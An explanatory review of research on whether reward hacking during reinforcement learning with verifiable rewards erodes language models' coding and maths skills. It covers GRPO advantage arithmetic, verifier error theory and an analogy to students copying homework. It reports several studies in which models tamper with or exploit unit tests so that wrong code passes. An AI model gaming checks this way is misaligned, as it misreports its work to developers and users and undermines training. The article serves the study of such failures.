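# Does reward hacking during reinforcement learning erode the skill being trained?

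## What it would mean for cheating to erode a skill

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use it heavily to improve language models at programming and mathematics. Sometimes a model finds a way to get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, or exploiting for short. A loophole is the flaw in the task or its checker that makes an exploit possible. Much of the research is about how to detect or prevent exploiting. A narrower question is what happens to the skill that the training should have built.

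Wong, Engels and Nanda give a small, clear example of reward hacking in *Steering RL Training* (2025). They trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about four billion parameters, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers. The model received a reward when its code passed a set of tests. The set-up had a deliberate flaw that let the model interfere with the tests so that wrong code could pass. Nobody told the model about the flaw, and before training it exploited the flaw, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. Within 80 to 100 training steps, exploits outnumbered honest solutions in every run. After training, the model exploited the flaw about 79% of the time on new problems that had it.

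A model that games 79% of problems has not necessarily become a worse programmer. It might have lost the ability to program. It might have stayed about as good as it was and missed the improvement that training without cheating would have brought. Or it might write good code as soon as somebody fixes the tests.

### How the reward works

The training method here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program or model called the verifier automatically checks each answer to determine the reward. Lambert's textbook on the later stages of language-model training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a simple programming example. The model has to write a function that returns any given term of the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it. Three tests compare the function's output with known values, and the reward is 1 if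 all three pass and 0 otherwise. The training procedure samples several answers to each of many problems, makes the rewarded answers more likely, and repeats, sometimes going over the same problems hundreds of times.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem. In the LeetCode case, the model produced 16 rollouts per problem, and the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compared each rollout's reward with the average for its group. The difference, called the rollout's advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it.

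In Lambert's example, a program that stored the three expected values would earn the same reward as one that computed the sequence. Researchers therefore distinguish two scores. The proxy reward is the score the model trains on, such as passing the visible tests. The true reward measures what the designer wanted, and researchers use it only for measurement. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic puzzle inside a small coding task so that they could compute both scores exactly. They count a rollout as exploiting when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

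Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", recalls that the original plan was to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" fitted better because a test can score a program even when many different programs would be correct. This makes the method widely usable, but it also means that the verifier checks something weaker than correctness.

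A wrong answer that the verifier rewards is a false positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that test suites for code are especially prone to false positives. In one of those studies, an automated attacker tried to find patches that passed the tests but were already known to be incorrect. It succeeded on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of software repair. A model can't learn to exploit false positives that occur at random, because nothing it does causes them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors a model can learn to trigger can make progress stall or reverse.

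Could the trainers simply watch the reward and notice that something is wrong? Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show why they could not. Let $p_G$ be the probability that a rollout is correct and $p_H$ the probability that it is wrong but accepted. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the average reward is

$$p = p_G + p_H.$$

Training increases the sum of two shares: the problems a model solves and the problems on which it exploits the verifier. A model that solves 80% of its problems and exploits none gets the same average reward as one that solves 5% and exploits 75%. Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect exploiting from the training record alone. They compare two situations with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are not. The verifier gives identical rewards in both, so the logs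 look the same. Telling them apart requires outside information about correctness, such as a person reading the rollouts and finding tampered tests.

The usual outside check is held-out accuracy, which is measured on problems not used in training and scored in a way the model cannot exploit. When the proxy reward stays high while the true reward stalls, the run has reached a plateau. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports this on two reasoning tasks, where training accuracy climbed steeply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated. When the true reward falls, the run has collapsed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run that rewarded the model separately for right answers and for some desirable behaviours. By step 1302 the reward was still rising while accuracy fell, and only the held-out accuracy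 revealed the fall.

### Three harms and how to tell them apart

A low true reward can mean three different things, and each needs its own comparison.

Missed learning means that the trained model is less skilled than it would have been without the loophole. The model can still be more skilled than it was before training. To detect missed learning, researchers need a baseline in which the same starting model is trained on the same problems with the loophole closed.

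A skill is displaced when the model can still do the task but exploits a loophole instead whenever one is available. The relevant comparison is between the same model's behavior on problems with the loophole and on problems without it.

A model has lost skill if it does worse after training than it did before on problems that have no loophole to exploit.

Some invented numbers show how much the answers can differ. Accuracy here means the share of problems the model solves without cheating, and neither the untrained model nor the baseline ever cheats.

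| Invented accuracies | Loophole open | Loophole closed |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 20% | 20% |
| Loophole-free baseline | 35% | 35% |
| Exploiting model | 5% | 24% |

On loophole-free problems, the exploiting model scores 4 points higher than it did before training, so that comparison shows no harm. But it scores 11 points lower than the baseline on the same problems, which means it missed more than two thirds of the improvement that training could have delivered. With the loophole open it solves only 5%, but it regains 19 points when the loophole closes. The invented model therefore shows missed learning and displaced skill, but no lost skill. If it also exploited the loophole on 85% of the open problems, its proxy reward there would be 90%, compared with the baseline's 35%.

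Very different models could produce the same 5%. If the exploiting model had scored 34% with the loophole closed, it would have kept almost all of its skill but stopped using it. If it had scored 12%, training would have destroyed some of what the model could do at the start.

The distinction also matters for remedies such as inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting is allowed, then remove that instruction at test time. They hope the exploiting will stop once the instruction is gone. Even if it does, the model can only do good work if it still has the skill.

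Few studies make all three comparisons. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests for missed learning by measuring how much less true reward a model earns when trained with a flawed verifier than a control trained on the exact reward. The control earned more in every replication run, and the difference was statistically significant in most. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), which works with simulated grids and robots rather than language models, compares its agents with an "Oracle" trained on the true reward, which can reveal missed learning, and with a frozen copy that stops learning after pretraining, which can reveal lost skill. The LeetCode experiment allows all three comparisons.

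Even the right comparison can mislead. A model may have formed such a strong habit of using an exploit that it keeps trying after the loophole is closed. The attempt then fails and the answer scores zero, which looks like lost skill even though the model might have solved the problem had it tried. For this reason *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, recommends reporting whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is gone. *Steering RL Training* reduces the problem by leaving any mention of the checking function out of its loophole-free problems. Two training runs with identical settings can also end up far apart by chance. Wong, Engels and Nanda ran each condition three times and sampled ten answers per problem, and they warn that a single run would often have led them to the wrong conclusion. The baseline also has to learn something during training, because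 otherwise the comparison can't show whether cheating reduced learning. Theirs did so only with a fairly large training set.

How often a model exploits is another separate quantity. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The difference is suggestive evidence that such training encourages exploiting, but it doesn't show whether R1-Zero is better or worse at the tasks themselves.

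### What researchers expect to find

Khalifa and colleagues argue that exploiting crowds out learning. When a rollout uses an exploit, the model doesn't practise solving the problem, and because the exploit earns a reward, training makes later rollouts more likely to use it too. In their runs, exploiting took hold as the true reward stalled or fell, and they describe it as a competing behaviour that "displaces genuine reasoning under sufficient optimization pressure". They also speak of unlearning, but their measurements don't establish it. They tracked true reward on puzzles where the loophole stayed open, so a fall could mean that a model still had the skill but had stopped using it. However, only two of the eight models that they trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to exploit, and the other six got better at the real task despite the flawed reward.

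The opposing view is that exploiting is mostly harmless to the skill, because models resort to it where they would have failed anyway. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested frontier coding models in an environment built so that the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer instead of working it out, and the attempts clustered on the hardest problems. If an exploit only replaces a failure, it doesn't displace a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi list a consistent result by Zhang, in which leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points and left held-out accuracy practically unchanged. But they also list a result by Egashira in which a model that could earn reward by triggering an error planted in the checker ended with 0.6% accuracy, against 85.6% for a model trained with a clean checker.

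Whether cheating erodes a skill depends mainly on the problems the model solves only occasionally. Training would normally amplify those rare successes, but a reliable exploit might prevent that. Problems the model never solves don't carry this risk, because they have no successes to amplify. The effect should also depend on how much of the training can be exploited. In mixed-reward training, where a model can exploit only some of the tasks, steps or reward terms, it still practices the skill on the rest, which may be enough to keep the skill growing.

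A third position is that exploiting needs skill, or even builds it. To interfere with a test, a model has to read code and work out how the check operates. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, one of the two models that learned to exploit changed the puzzle into one it could solve and then solved it, which took some real arithmetic. Gui argues instead that exploiting is a shortcut learned in training environments that leak the answer, and not a sign of intelligence. If exploiting only needs skill, stronger models should find more loopholes, but they could still get worse afterwards. If it also builds the skill being trained, an exploiting model should at least match the loophole-free baseline once the loophole closes. This second prediction is much more demanding, and skill at defeating tests may not be skill at writing programs.

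### Why students are a useful comparison

Students who copy are in a similar position. A teacher who marks homework by its answers gives a copied answer the same mark as one the student worked out. The student's score on an exam where copying is difficult corresponds to held-out performance. The three comparisons also carry over, since the exam score can be compared with the scores of similar students who did the work themselves, with the student's own homework marks, and with the student's results from before the course.

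The comparison with students who cheat has limits. Students usually know that an exam is coming, so they have a reason to learn some of the material even while they copy. The proxy reward in a training run includes no equivalent of a later test without loopholes. Students also learn from unmarked practice and may pick up something from the solution they copy, whereas a model in RLVR learns only through the reward. A student who copies misses practice but, apart from ordinary forgetting, keeps what they knew. When a model exploits a loophole, training makes the exploit more likely by changing the same weights that hold the model's programming skill. Lost skill is therefore a more direct risk for a model than for a student, and evidence from classrooms is relevant mainly to missed learning.

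## What the training update does when an exploit pays

How strongly training reinforces an exploit depends on how the model's other rollouts on the same problem turned out. GRPO gives rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's reward, $m$ is the average reward in its group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training reinforces rollouts with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one. If every reward is 0 or 1, the formula simplifies, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) sets out, because $m$ is then the share of rollouts that earned the reward. Rewarded rollouts get $\sqrt{(1-m)/m}$ and the others get $-\sqrt{m/(1-m)}$. Here are four groups of eight:

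| Rollouts in the group | Advantage with reward | Advantage without reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 6 wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 correct, 4 exploits, 2 wrong | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 correct or exploits, in any mix | 0 | none in group |
| 1 exploit, 7 wrong | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The first two groups contain the same number of correct solutions, but each correct solution in the second group gets a third as much reinforcement because the exploits raise the average reward. Each exploit gets as much reinforcement as each correct solution, and the second group has twice as many exploits as correct solutions.

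When all eight rollouts earn the reward, every advantage is zero, so the problem has no effect on the model. Some versions of the method drop such groups. The version in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for instance, keeps a group only if it contains both accepted and rejected answers.

The largest advantage in the table goes to an exploit on a problem that the model otherwise failed. Lambert explains that when nearly all rollouts fail, or nearly all pass, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it enlarges the advantages. In a group of 16, an exploit that was the only rewarded rollout would get +3.87. This matters most for problems that a model solves only occasionally. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time produces no correct answer in about two thirds of its groups of eight, so an exploit in one of those groups is reinforced while no correct solution is.

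Details of the method change the exact sizes but not the signs. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the sizes vary with the group size and with the convention for computing the standard deviation. Under the other common convention, +1.73 becomes +1.62. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Gupta and Joshi describe, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the lone exploit would get +0.88 and each of the two correct answers in the first group would get +0.75.

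### Honest attempts against exploits

An honest attempt can fail, and training counts the failures as well as the successes. Suppose that half of a model's rollouts are honest attempts, which succeed 40% of the time, and half are exploits, which succeed 98% of the time. The average reward is then

$$0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.98 = 0.69,$$

with a standard deviation of 0.46. An honest success has an advantage of +0.67 and an honest failure has −1.49. Since failures are more common, the average honest attempt gets −0.63, while the average exploit gets +0.63. Training therefore makes the particular solutions that worked more likely, but makes honest trying as a whole less likely.

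The imbalance is self-reinforcing. Once 90% of rollouts are exploits, the average reward is 0.92, so an honest success gets an advantage of only +0.29, while an honest failure gets −3.44. But if the exploit worked only 30% of the time, the exploit would have the negative average advantage instead. In this simple picture, the strategy with the higher success rate becomes more common.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed both directions within single runs. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on LeetCode problems and let them alter the code that tested their programs. In roughly the first ten steps, the models often altered the tests, but so badly that their own programs still failed. They then went back to writing honest solutions, which seldom passed because the problems were hard. After about step 25 they returned to altering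 the tests, this time successfully, and exploits dominated the rest of training. This pattern occurred in all five runs of each model.

Two further tests support the idea that models return to exploiting because honest reward is scarce. In the first, which used easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, still did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Exploiting took over sooner in both models when the limit was lower. This second test is more convincing because it changes how much honest reward is available without changing the problems. Scarce honest reward would also explain why some models trained to write kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips, exploit when they can't solve the task.

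### Lost signal, displacement and overwriting

The update can harm a skill in different ways. On problems with an open loophole, the probability of a correct answer is roughly

$$P(\text{correct}) = h \times s,$$

where $h$ is the share of rollouts that are honest attempts and $s$ is the share of honest attempts that succeed. The skill itself is $s$.

Displacement is a fall in $h$. The model exploits more and tries less, but its attempts may be as good as ever. They can even be improving, because an honest success always has a higher advantage than an honest failure in the same group. To see how fast, imagine a model in which separate parameters control the choice of strategy and the skill. For large groups, the average push on the skill parameter is then

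$$\frac{h\,s(1-s)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is again the standard deviation of the rewards. With the success rates from the example above, the push is 53% of its loophole-free value when half of the rollouts are exploits. It falls to 18% when nine tenths are exploits and to 3% when 99% are. So displacement leads to missed learning even if it doesn't damage the skill directly, because the model gets less and less practice.

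Lost signal means that the rewards no longer distinguish between rollouts. In the same example, when half of the rollouts are exploits, all eight rollouts earn the full reward in about 5% of groups. That rises to 52% of groups at 90% exploits and 81% at 99%. The model learns nothing from those groups, however many exploits they contain. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) attributes plateaus to this loss of signal, with training stalling once the verifier accepts almost everything. Lost signal also causes missed learning, and it can happen without displacement. For example, if an exploit only adds a harmless phrase to an otherwise honest answer, the model still does the task, but it earns the reward whether or not its answer is right.

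Overwriting is a fall in $s$, and only overwriting produces lost skill. A real model doesn't have separate parameters for strategy and skill, so an update that makes an exploit more likely can also make honest attempts worse. Egashira and colleagues propose the conditional advantage to predict when training will suppress useful behavior. They score each rollout with a perfect checker, compute advantages from those scores, and average them over the rollouts that contain the pattern the faulty verifier rewards. In the group with two correct answers, four exploits and two wrong answers, each exploit has a true advantage of −0.58 but a training advantage of +0.58, so training reinforces responses that a perfect checker would discourage. In their experiments, patterns that were common at the start tended to lead to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to plateaus if it was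 positive.

A negative conditional advantage doesn't by itself prove overwriting, because displacement also lowers the number of correct answers while the loophole is open, even if $s$ stays constant.

### Random errors slow learning

Not every false positive is an opportunity to exploit. Suppose that a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $f$ and rejects a correct one with probability $n$, regardless of anything else about the answer. A correct answer then earns $1-n$ on average and a wrong one earns $f$. The difference is

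$$J = (1-n) - f = 1 - f - n,$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that might as well toss a coin. Subtracting the group mean doesn't change the difference between correct and wrong answers, and dividing by the standard deviation turns it into $J/\sigma$.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what this does over a whole training run. If $w$ is the share of wrong answers on a problem and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then in the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer,

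$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2.$$

One factor of $w(1-w)$ appears because a group needs both correct and wrong answers before training can favor one over the other. The second factor appears because a probability close to 0 or 1 responds less to a change in the model's parameters. Everything on the right side of the equation except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether wrong answers become more or less common. Wrong answers eventually disappear if $J$ is positive and completely replace correct ones if $J$ is negative. If $J$ is zero, there is no systematic change.

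So as long as $J$ is positive, random errors change how fast the model learns but not what it ends up learning. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with $J = 0.5$ takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. The same equation shows that even with a perfect verifier, the model improves slowly on problems it rarely solves. It improves about twelve times as fast on a problem it solves half of the time as on one it solves 5% of the time, and it doesn't improve at all on a problem it never solves.

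Rad and colleagues tested the prediction with Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters. They trained it on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with eight rollouts per problem, and randomly corrupted the test results. They repeated each condition five times and measured accuracy on a separate set of 594 problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of that set.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
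|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change follows the sign of $J$ closely. A verifier that accepted 70% of wrong answers still improved the model a little, whereas one that was only slightly worse than chance left it almost unable to solve anything. That last row is a clear case of lost skill, because accuracy on problems the model hadn't trained on fell far below its starting value, but the loss had nothing to do with exploiting. Rad and colleagues warn that part of the fall may come from answers that grew past the length limit, which the training software scored as failures.

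The other half of the prediction, that noisy training eventually catches up, remains untested here. The noisy runs were still behind after 1,410 steps. Between the two runs with $J = 0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The equation suggests a reason. When the model's accuracy is 12.8%, a verifier that rejects most correct answers gives out few rewards, so $\sigma$ is small and $J/\sigma$ is more than twice as large as for a verifier that accepts most wrong answers. According to the rates that Rad and colleagues derive, false negatives should do more harm than false positives late in training.

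Other studies of random errors agree only in part. Gupta and Joshi report that in a study by Lv, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when rewards were clean. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though $J$ was 0.4. The training set-up matters too. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model (a KL penalty). Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at a mixture of correct and wrong answers that depends on $J$, so more steps would not make up for the errors.

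### Why the result doesn't cover exploits

The analysis assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of acceptance. This fails when there is a loophole, because an ordinary mistake may have almost no chance of acceptance while an exploit has a 98% chance. The false-positive rate averages over both, so it rises as the model exploits more. On this basis, Egashira and colleagues distinguish random errors, whose rates stay fixed throughout training, from systematic errors, which a model can learn to trigger or avoid.

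A verifier that looks excellent at the start of training can therefore be poor by the end. If only one wrong answer in a thousand is an exploit, $J$ is about 0.999 and the equation predicts almost perfect learning. If the model later exploits whenever it doesn't solve the problem, $J$ falls to 0.02. It never becomes negative, because the verifier still accepts every correct answer. According to the equation, the model should therefore keep improving, however slowly, but its accuracy can collapse.

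Moya and colleagues produced such a collapse in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% answers that the verifier rejects. If the model reproduced this mixture, the verifier's $J$ would be about 0.57, which should slow learning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

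The task was within the model's ability. When Moya and colleagues added a correction based on checking whether each accepted answer was actually correct, the same model reached 97.2%. The comparison shows how much the loophole lowered performance in this setting, but not whether the model lost any skill, because the hint was in every prompt and copying it always earned reward.

Their theory describes the missing competition between correct answers and exploits. For each kind of answer, let $\bar s$ be the direction in which the model's weights must move to make that kind more likely, with $G$ for correct answers, $H$ for exploits and $N$ for rejected answers. Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are exploits. This share grows exactly when

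$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term measures whether moving the model from rejected answers towards correct ones also moves it from correct answers towards exploits. It can be negative, in which case learning the task limits exploiting. The second term is never negative and, if the directions stay the same, grows as exploits become more common. An exploit that is already widespread is therefore harder to displace.

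In simulations with a much simpler learner, the change in correctness depended on what share of accepted answers were exploits at the start. When the share was 10%, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. The 30% case is a problem for anyone monitoring a run, because early progress on the real task may not last.

The starting share can't be the whole explanation. Wong, Engels and Nanda's LeetCode model almost never used an exploit before training but did so most of the time by the end. One likely reason is that the same exploit works on every problem with the same flaw, whereas each problem needs its own solution. Reinforcing the exploit on one problem therefore makes it more likely on the next. Rad and colleagues' equation leaves out this effect because it treats each problem separately. Moya and colleagues' theory allows for it,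 but models training on the plain average reward rather than GRPO's advantages. Gupta and Joshi list a full theory of exploitable errors under GRPO as an open problem.

### When exploiting and skill could be complements

Economists have studied a related problem in the design of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect such pay to make teachers work harder. Opponents expect teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some teachers also cheat, and Holmstrom and Milgrom mention one in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to students to improve a performance rating.

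In their model, a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into a task that the employer can measure and $t_2$ into one that the employer can't. The teacher's personal cost is $C(t_1, t_2)$, and the employer pays $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance. The teacher increases each kind of effort until a little more would cost as much as it pays. For the measured task that means $C_1 = \alpha$, where the subscript denotes the cost of a little more effort on task 1. For the unmeasured task it means $C_2 = 0$. Effort there need not be zero, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like their work up to a point. A change in pay then changes the unmeasured effort by

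$$\frac{dt_2}{d\alpha} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2}.$$

The denominator is positive under their assumptions about costs, so the sign of the effect on the unmeasured task depends on $C_{12}$, which is how effort on one task changes the cost of more effort on the other. If $C_{12}$ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and paying for test scores draws effort away from the unmeasured task. If it is negative, they are complements, and paying for test scores increases effort on both. If it is zero, effort on the unmeasured task doesn't change.

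The best pay scheme depends on whether the tasks are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, the employer has reason to pay more for test scores. If they are perfect substitutes, so that an hour spent on one is an hour less for the other, and the employer needs both, a fixed wage is best even if test scores measure the first task perfectly.

Within a single rollout, exploiting and solving are usually substitutes, since a model that has disabled a test gets no extra reward for also writing a working program. Across a training run the relationship is less obvious, because it depends on how the updates change the weights. Exploiting and skill are complements if the update that makes an exploit more likely also raises $s$, the accuracy of honest attempts. That is plausible when the exploit includes part of the real work, such as reading a test closely enough to infer what the program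 should do. It is much less plausible for a fixed trick that the model can repeat without looking at the problem. Even an exploit that raises $s$ would do so less over time, since its advantage shrinks towards zero as it becomes reliable and common.

Wu and Tang's runs hint that skill at the task can help a model exploit, though this is not evidence that exploiting improves the skill. The models tampered more effectively after a period of honest problem solving, and Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts had taught them what kind of output passes.

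Holmstrom and Milgrom's economic model is also limited as a guide to lost skill because it describes displacement but not overwriting, in which the reward for one task damages the ability to do another. The teachers in the model choose how to spend their effort, and one who neglects writing lessons for a year can resume them when the pay scheme changes.

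## Students who copy: what observational studies found

Students who copy their homework tend to do worse on exams than classmates who don't. Copying may be the cause, since a student who copies a problem misses the practice of solving it. But students who copy may also care less about the course, and some may copy because they have already fallen behind. Researchers also have to work out who copied, usually without seeing it happen.

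### Copied homework and exam results

Palazzo, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Patterns, correlates, and reduction of homework copying*, analysed four terms of submissions to MasteringPhysics, an online homework system used in physics courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The system recorded when each student opened a problem and when they entered the correct answer. Science News' *Homework makes the grade* describes three clusters of times. Some students took about ten minutes, others answered a day or two after opening the problem, and a third group typically answered correctly in about a minute, less time than it takes to read the question. The system showed problems one at a time, so students couldn't have worked out all the answers beforehand and typed them in together. The researchers concluded that the fastest students were copying.

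In fall 2003, about half of the students copied less than 10% of their problems, while a tenth copied more than half, according to The Tech's *MasteringPhysics copiers are more likely to fail 8.01T* (2010). On the final exam, the heavy copiers, who had copied 62% of their problems on average, scored 1.3 standard deviations below the students who copied least. A drop that large would move an average student to about the bottom tenth of the class. Extrapolating to a student who copied every problem gives a gap of about two standard deviations. Students who copied more than 30% of their problems were about three times as likely to fail the course as the rest.

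Differences in ability at the start of the course don't easily explain this. Palazzo and colleagues found that several measures of initial ability in mathematics and physics correlated weakly or not at all with copying. *A New Item Response Theory Model for Open-Ended Online Homework* (2015) also reports that, in one version of its statistical model, students of all abilities copied about 12% of their first attempts on average, although a few copied half.

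The copiers fell behind on exam problems that needed an algebraic answer, like the homework problems they had copied. Copying had no significant link with their conceptual learning, which the researchers measured with tests before and after the course. Lee argues in MIT News' *Homework copying can turn As into Cs, Bs into Ds* that this "strongly implies" that copying caused the decline, because copiers still learned the topics they didn't copy. A general dislike of physics should have lowered both kinds of score. However, students may learn concepts in class, but they need practice outside class to get good at algebraic problems, so a student who put little effort into both homework and exam preparation could show the same pattern.

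These results concern learning that copiers missed, not the loss of skills they already had. Palazzo and colleagues measured each student's score relative to the rest of the class, so a copier could fall far behind and still know more physics than at the start of the term.

### Copying as a response to falling behind

Even if copiers begin the course as able as everyone else, they may start copying because they are struggling. At MIT, students copied three times as often after the midterm exams as in the first three weeks. In MIT News, Palazzo attributed the increase to students needing about three weeks to find people to copy from. But the material also got harder, and students were more likely to copy difficult problems.

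Students who copied heavily also started their assignments later. Two nights before the weekly deadline, students who copied little or nothing had done about half of the assignment, while those who copied more than 30% of their problems had done only about 15%. Palazzo and colleagues conclude that time pressure from starting late was the immediate cause of copying. If the same students also put off studying for exams, that would lower their exam scores whether or not they copied.

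Chen, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism in the Age of Generative AI*, took early performance into account. They studied an introductory Python course with 550 students in fall 2022 and 433 in spring 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular. Students did their homework unsupervised but took their exams in a supervised computer lab without access to ChatGPT. The researchers looked for four signs of plagiarism in homework programs: Python features that the course hadn't taught, comments, unnecessary print statements, and code outside the function that the question asked for. They then fitted the equation

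$$F = \alpha + \beta E - \gamma c,$$

where $F$ is a student's final exam score out of 100, $E$ is the score on the first supervised exam, and $c$ is the share of later homework programs with at least one sign of plagiarism. The coefficient $\gamma$ is therefore the expected difference on the final between a student who copied every program and one who did equally well on the first exam but copied none.

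For a student with signs of plagiarism in every program, the equation predicts a loss of 47 points in the fall (95% confidence interval 35 to 60) and 36 in the spring (21 to 51). Few students copied nearly that much. For a student with signs of plagiarism in 20% of programs, the predicted loss is about 9 points in the fall and 7 in the spring.

The first exam is an imperfect control. The homework before it mostly covered following what a program does and writing single lines of code, and longer programs came later. A student who coped with the early material but found longer programs difficult might copy more and also do badly on the final, even if the copying did no harm.

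Errors in detecting plagiarism also affect the estimate. The four signs picked up about 85% of solutions the researchers had collected from ChatGPT and answer-sharing sites. Chen and colleagues think the signs missed a larger share of copied programs in practice, and that $\gamma$ is therefore too high. For example, if a student copied 40% of programs but only half of those showed a sign, the equation would attribute the whole loss to the detected 20%, making each copied program look twice as harmful as it was.

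Chen and colleagues had expected copying from ChatGPT to do more harm than copying from websites, because ChatGPT's answers might be harder for beginners to understand. Plagiarism rose modestly in the spring and its source appeared to shift towards ChatGPT, but the difference between the two values of $\gamma$ was not statistically significant. This would make sense if copying harms students mainly because they miss practice, which happens whatever the source of the answer. But the confidence intervals are wide enough that the difference could still be substantial.

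### Following students before and after they start using AI

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, had better evidence on which came first. They followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a Chinese county for up to 30 months. They surveyed the students on when they had first used generative AI, and compared how scores changed for users and for students who never used it. Before users started, the two groups had almost the same exam scores and followed the same trend.

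Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Their average time on an assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45. About four fifths of the users got high homework scores while working much faster than the fastest non-users, which suggests that AI was doing the work. Exam scores fell mostly among these students. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well on exams.

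Because exam scores didn't fall before students started using AI, poor results probably didn't push them into it. But a third factor could still explain both the AI use and the lower scores. For example, a student who loses interest in school might start using AI and stop studying in the same month. Strömberg and colleagues argue that if such sudden losses of interest were common, they would also show up among students who didn't use AI, but only five non-users' scores dropped by more than 20% over six months. This argument is strongest for 2022 and 2023, when few students used AI. By 2025, around 80% did, so a student who lost interest would probably have been a user anyway. Randomised trials avoid this problem because the researchers decide who gets help from AI.

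The entrance exams for high school and college cover several years of material, whereas the monthly exams mostly cover recent lessons. Monthly scores took about six months to fall by their full amount, while entrance-exam scores took about two years to fall by their full 18% for college and 24% for high school. This slower fall would be expected if students kept most of what they learned before they started using AI but learned less afterwards, because the gaps would grow as more of the exam covered later material. If AI use had quickly destroyed existing knowledge, entrance-exam scores should have fallen sooner. However, the entrance-exam estimates are less certain than the monthly ones because the researchers observed those exams only once or twice per student.

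Strömberg and colleagues relied on students to remember when they had started. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) instead compares two kinds of problem in ALEKS, an online mathematics system, so it doesn't need to identify users. Students can easily give word problems to a chatbot, but problems that use an interactive graph are harder to hand over. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time that college students spent on the word problems fell by 26.9%. The difference between the two kinds of problem disappeared when students were supervised, so they had probably not just become quicker at word problems. The fall in time is good evidence that many students hand over their work, but it doesn't show how much they would have learned from doing it.

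### Higher homework scores can hide unchanged learning

Copying raises homework scores, which can make learning appear to fall even when it hasn't. This makes it harder to interpret a 2020 study by Arnold Glass and Mengxue Kang of 2,433 students in 12 lecture courses at Rutgers University. Students answered short online homework quizzes after each lecture and later took exams in class, according to a review by the Fordham Institute, an education policy think tank. Between 2008 and 2017, the share of students who did worse on the exams than on the homework rose from 14% to 55%. Glass and Kang describe these students as not benefiting from correct homework answers.

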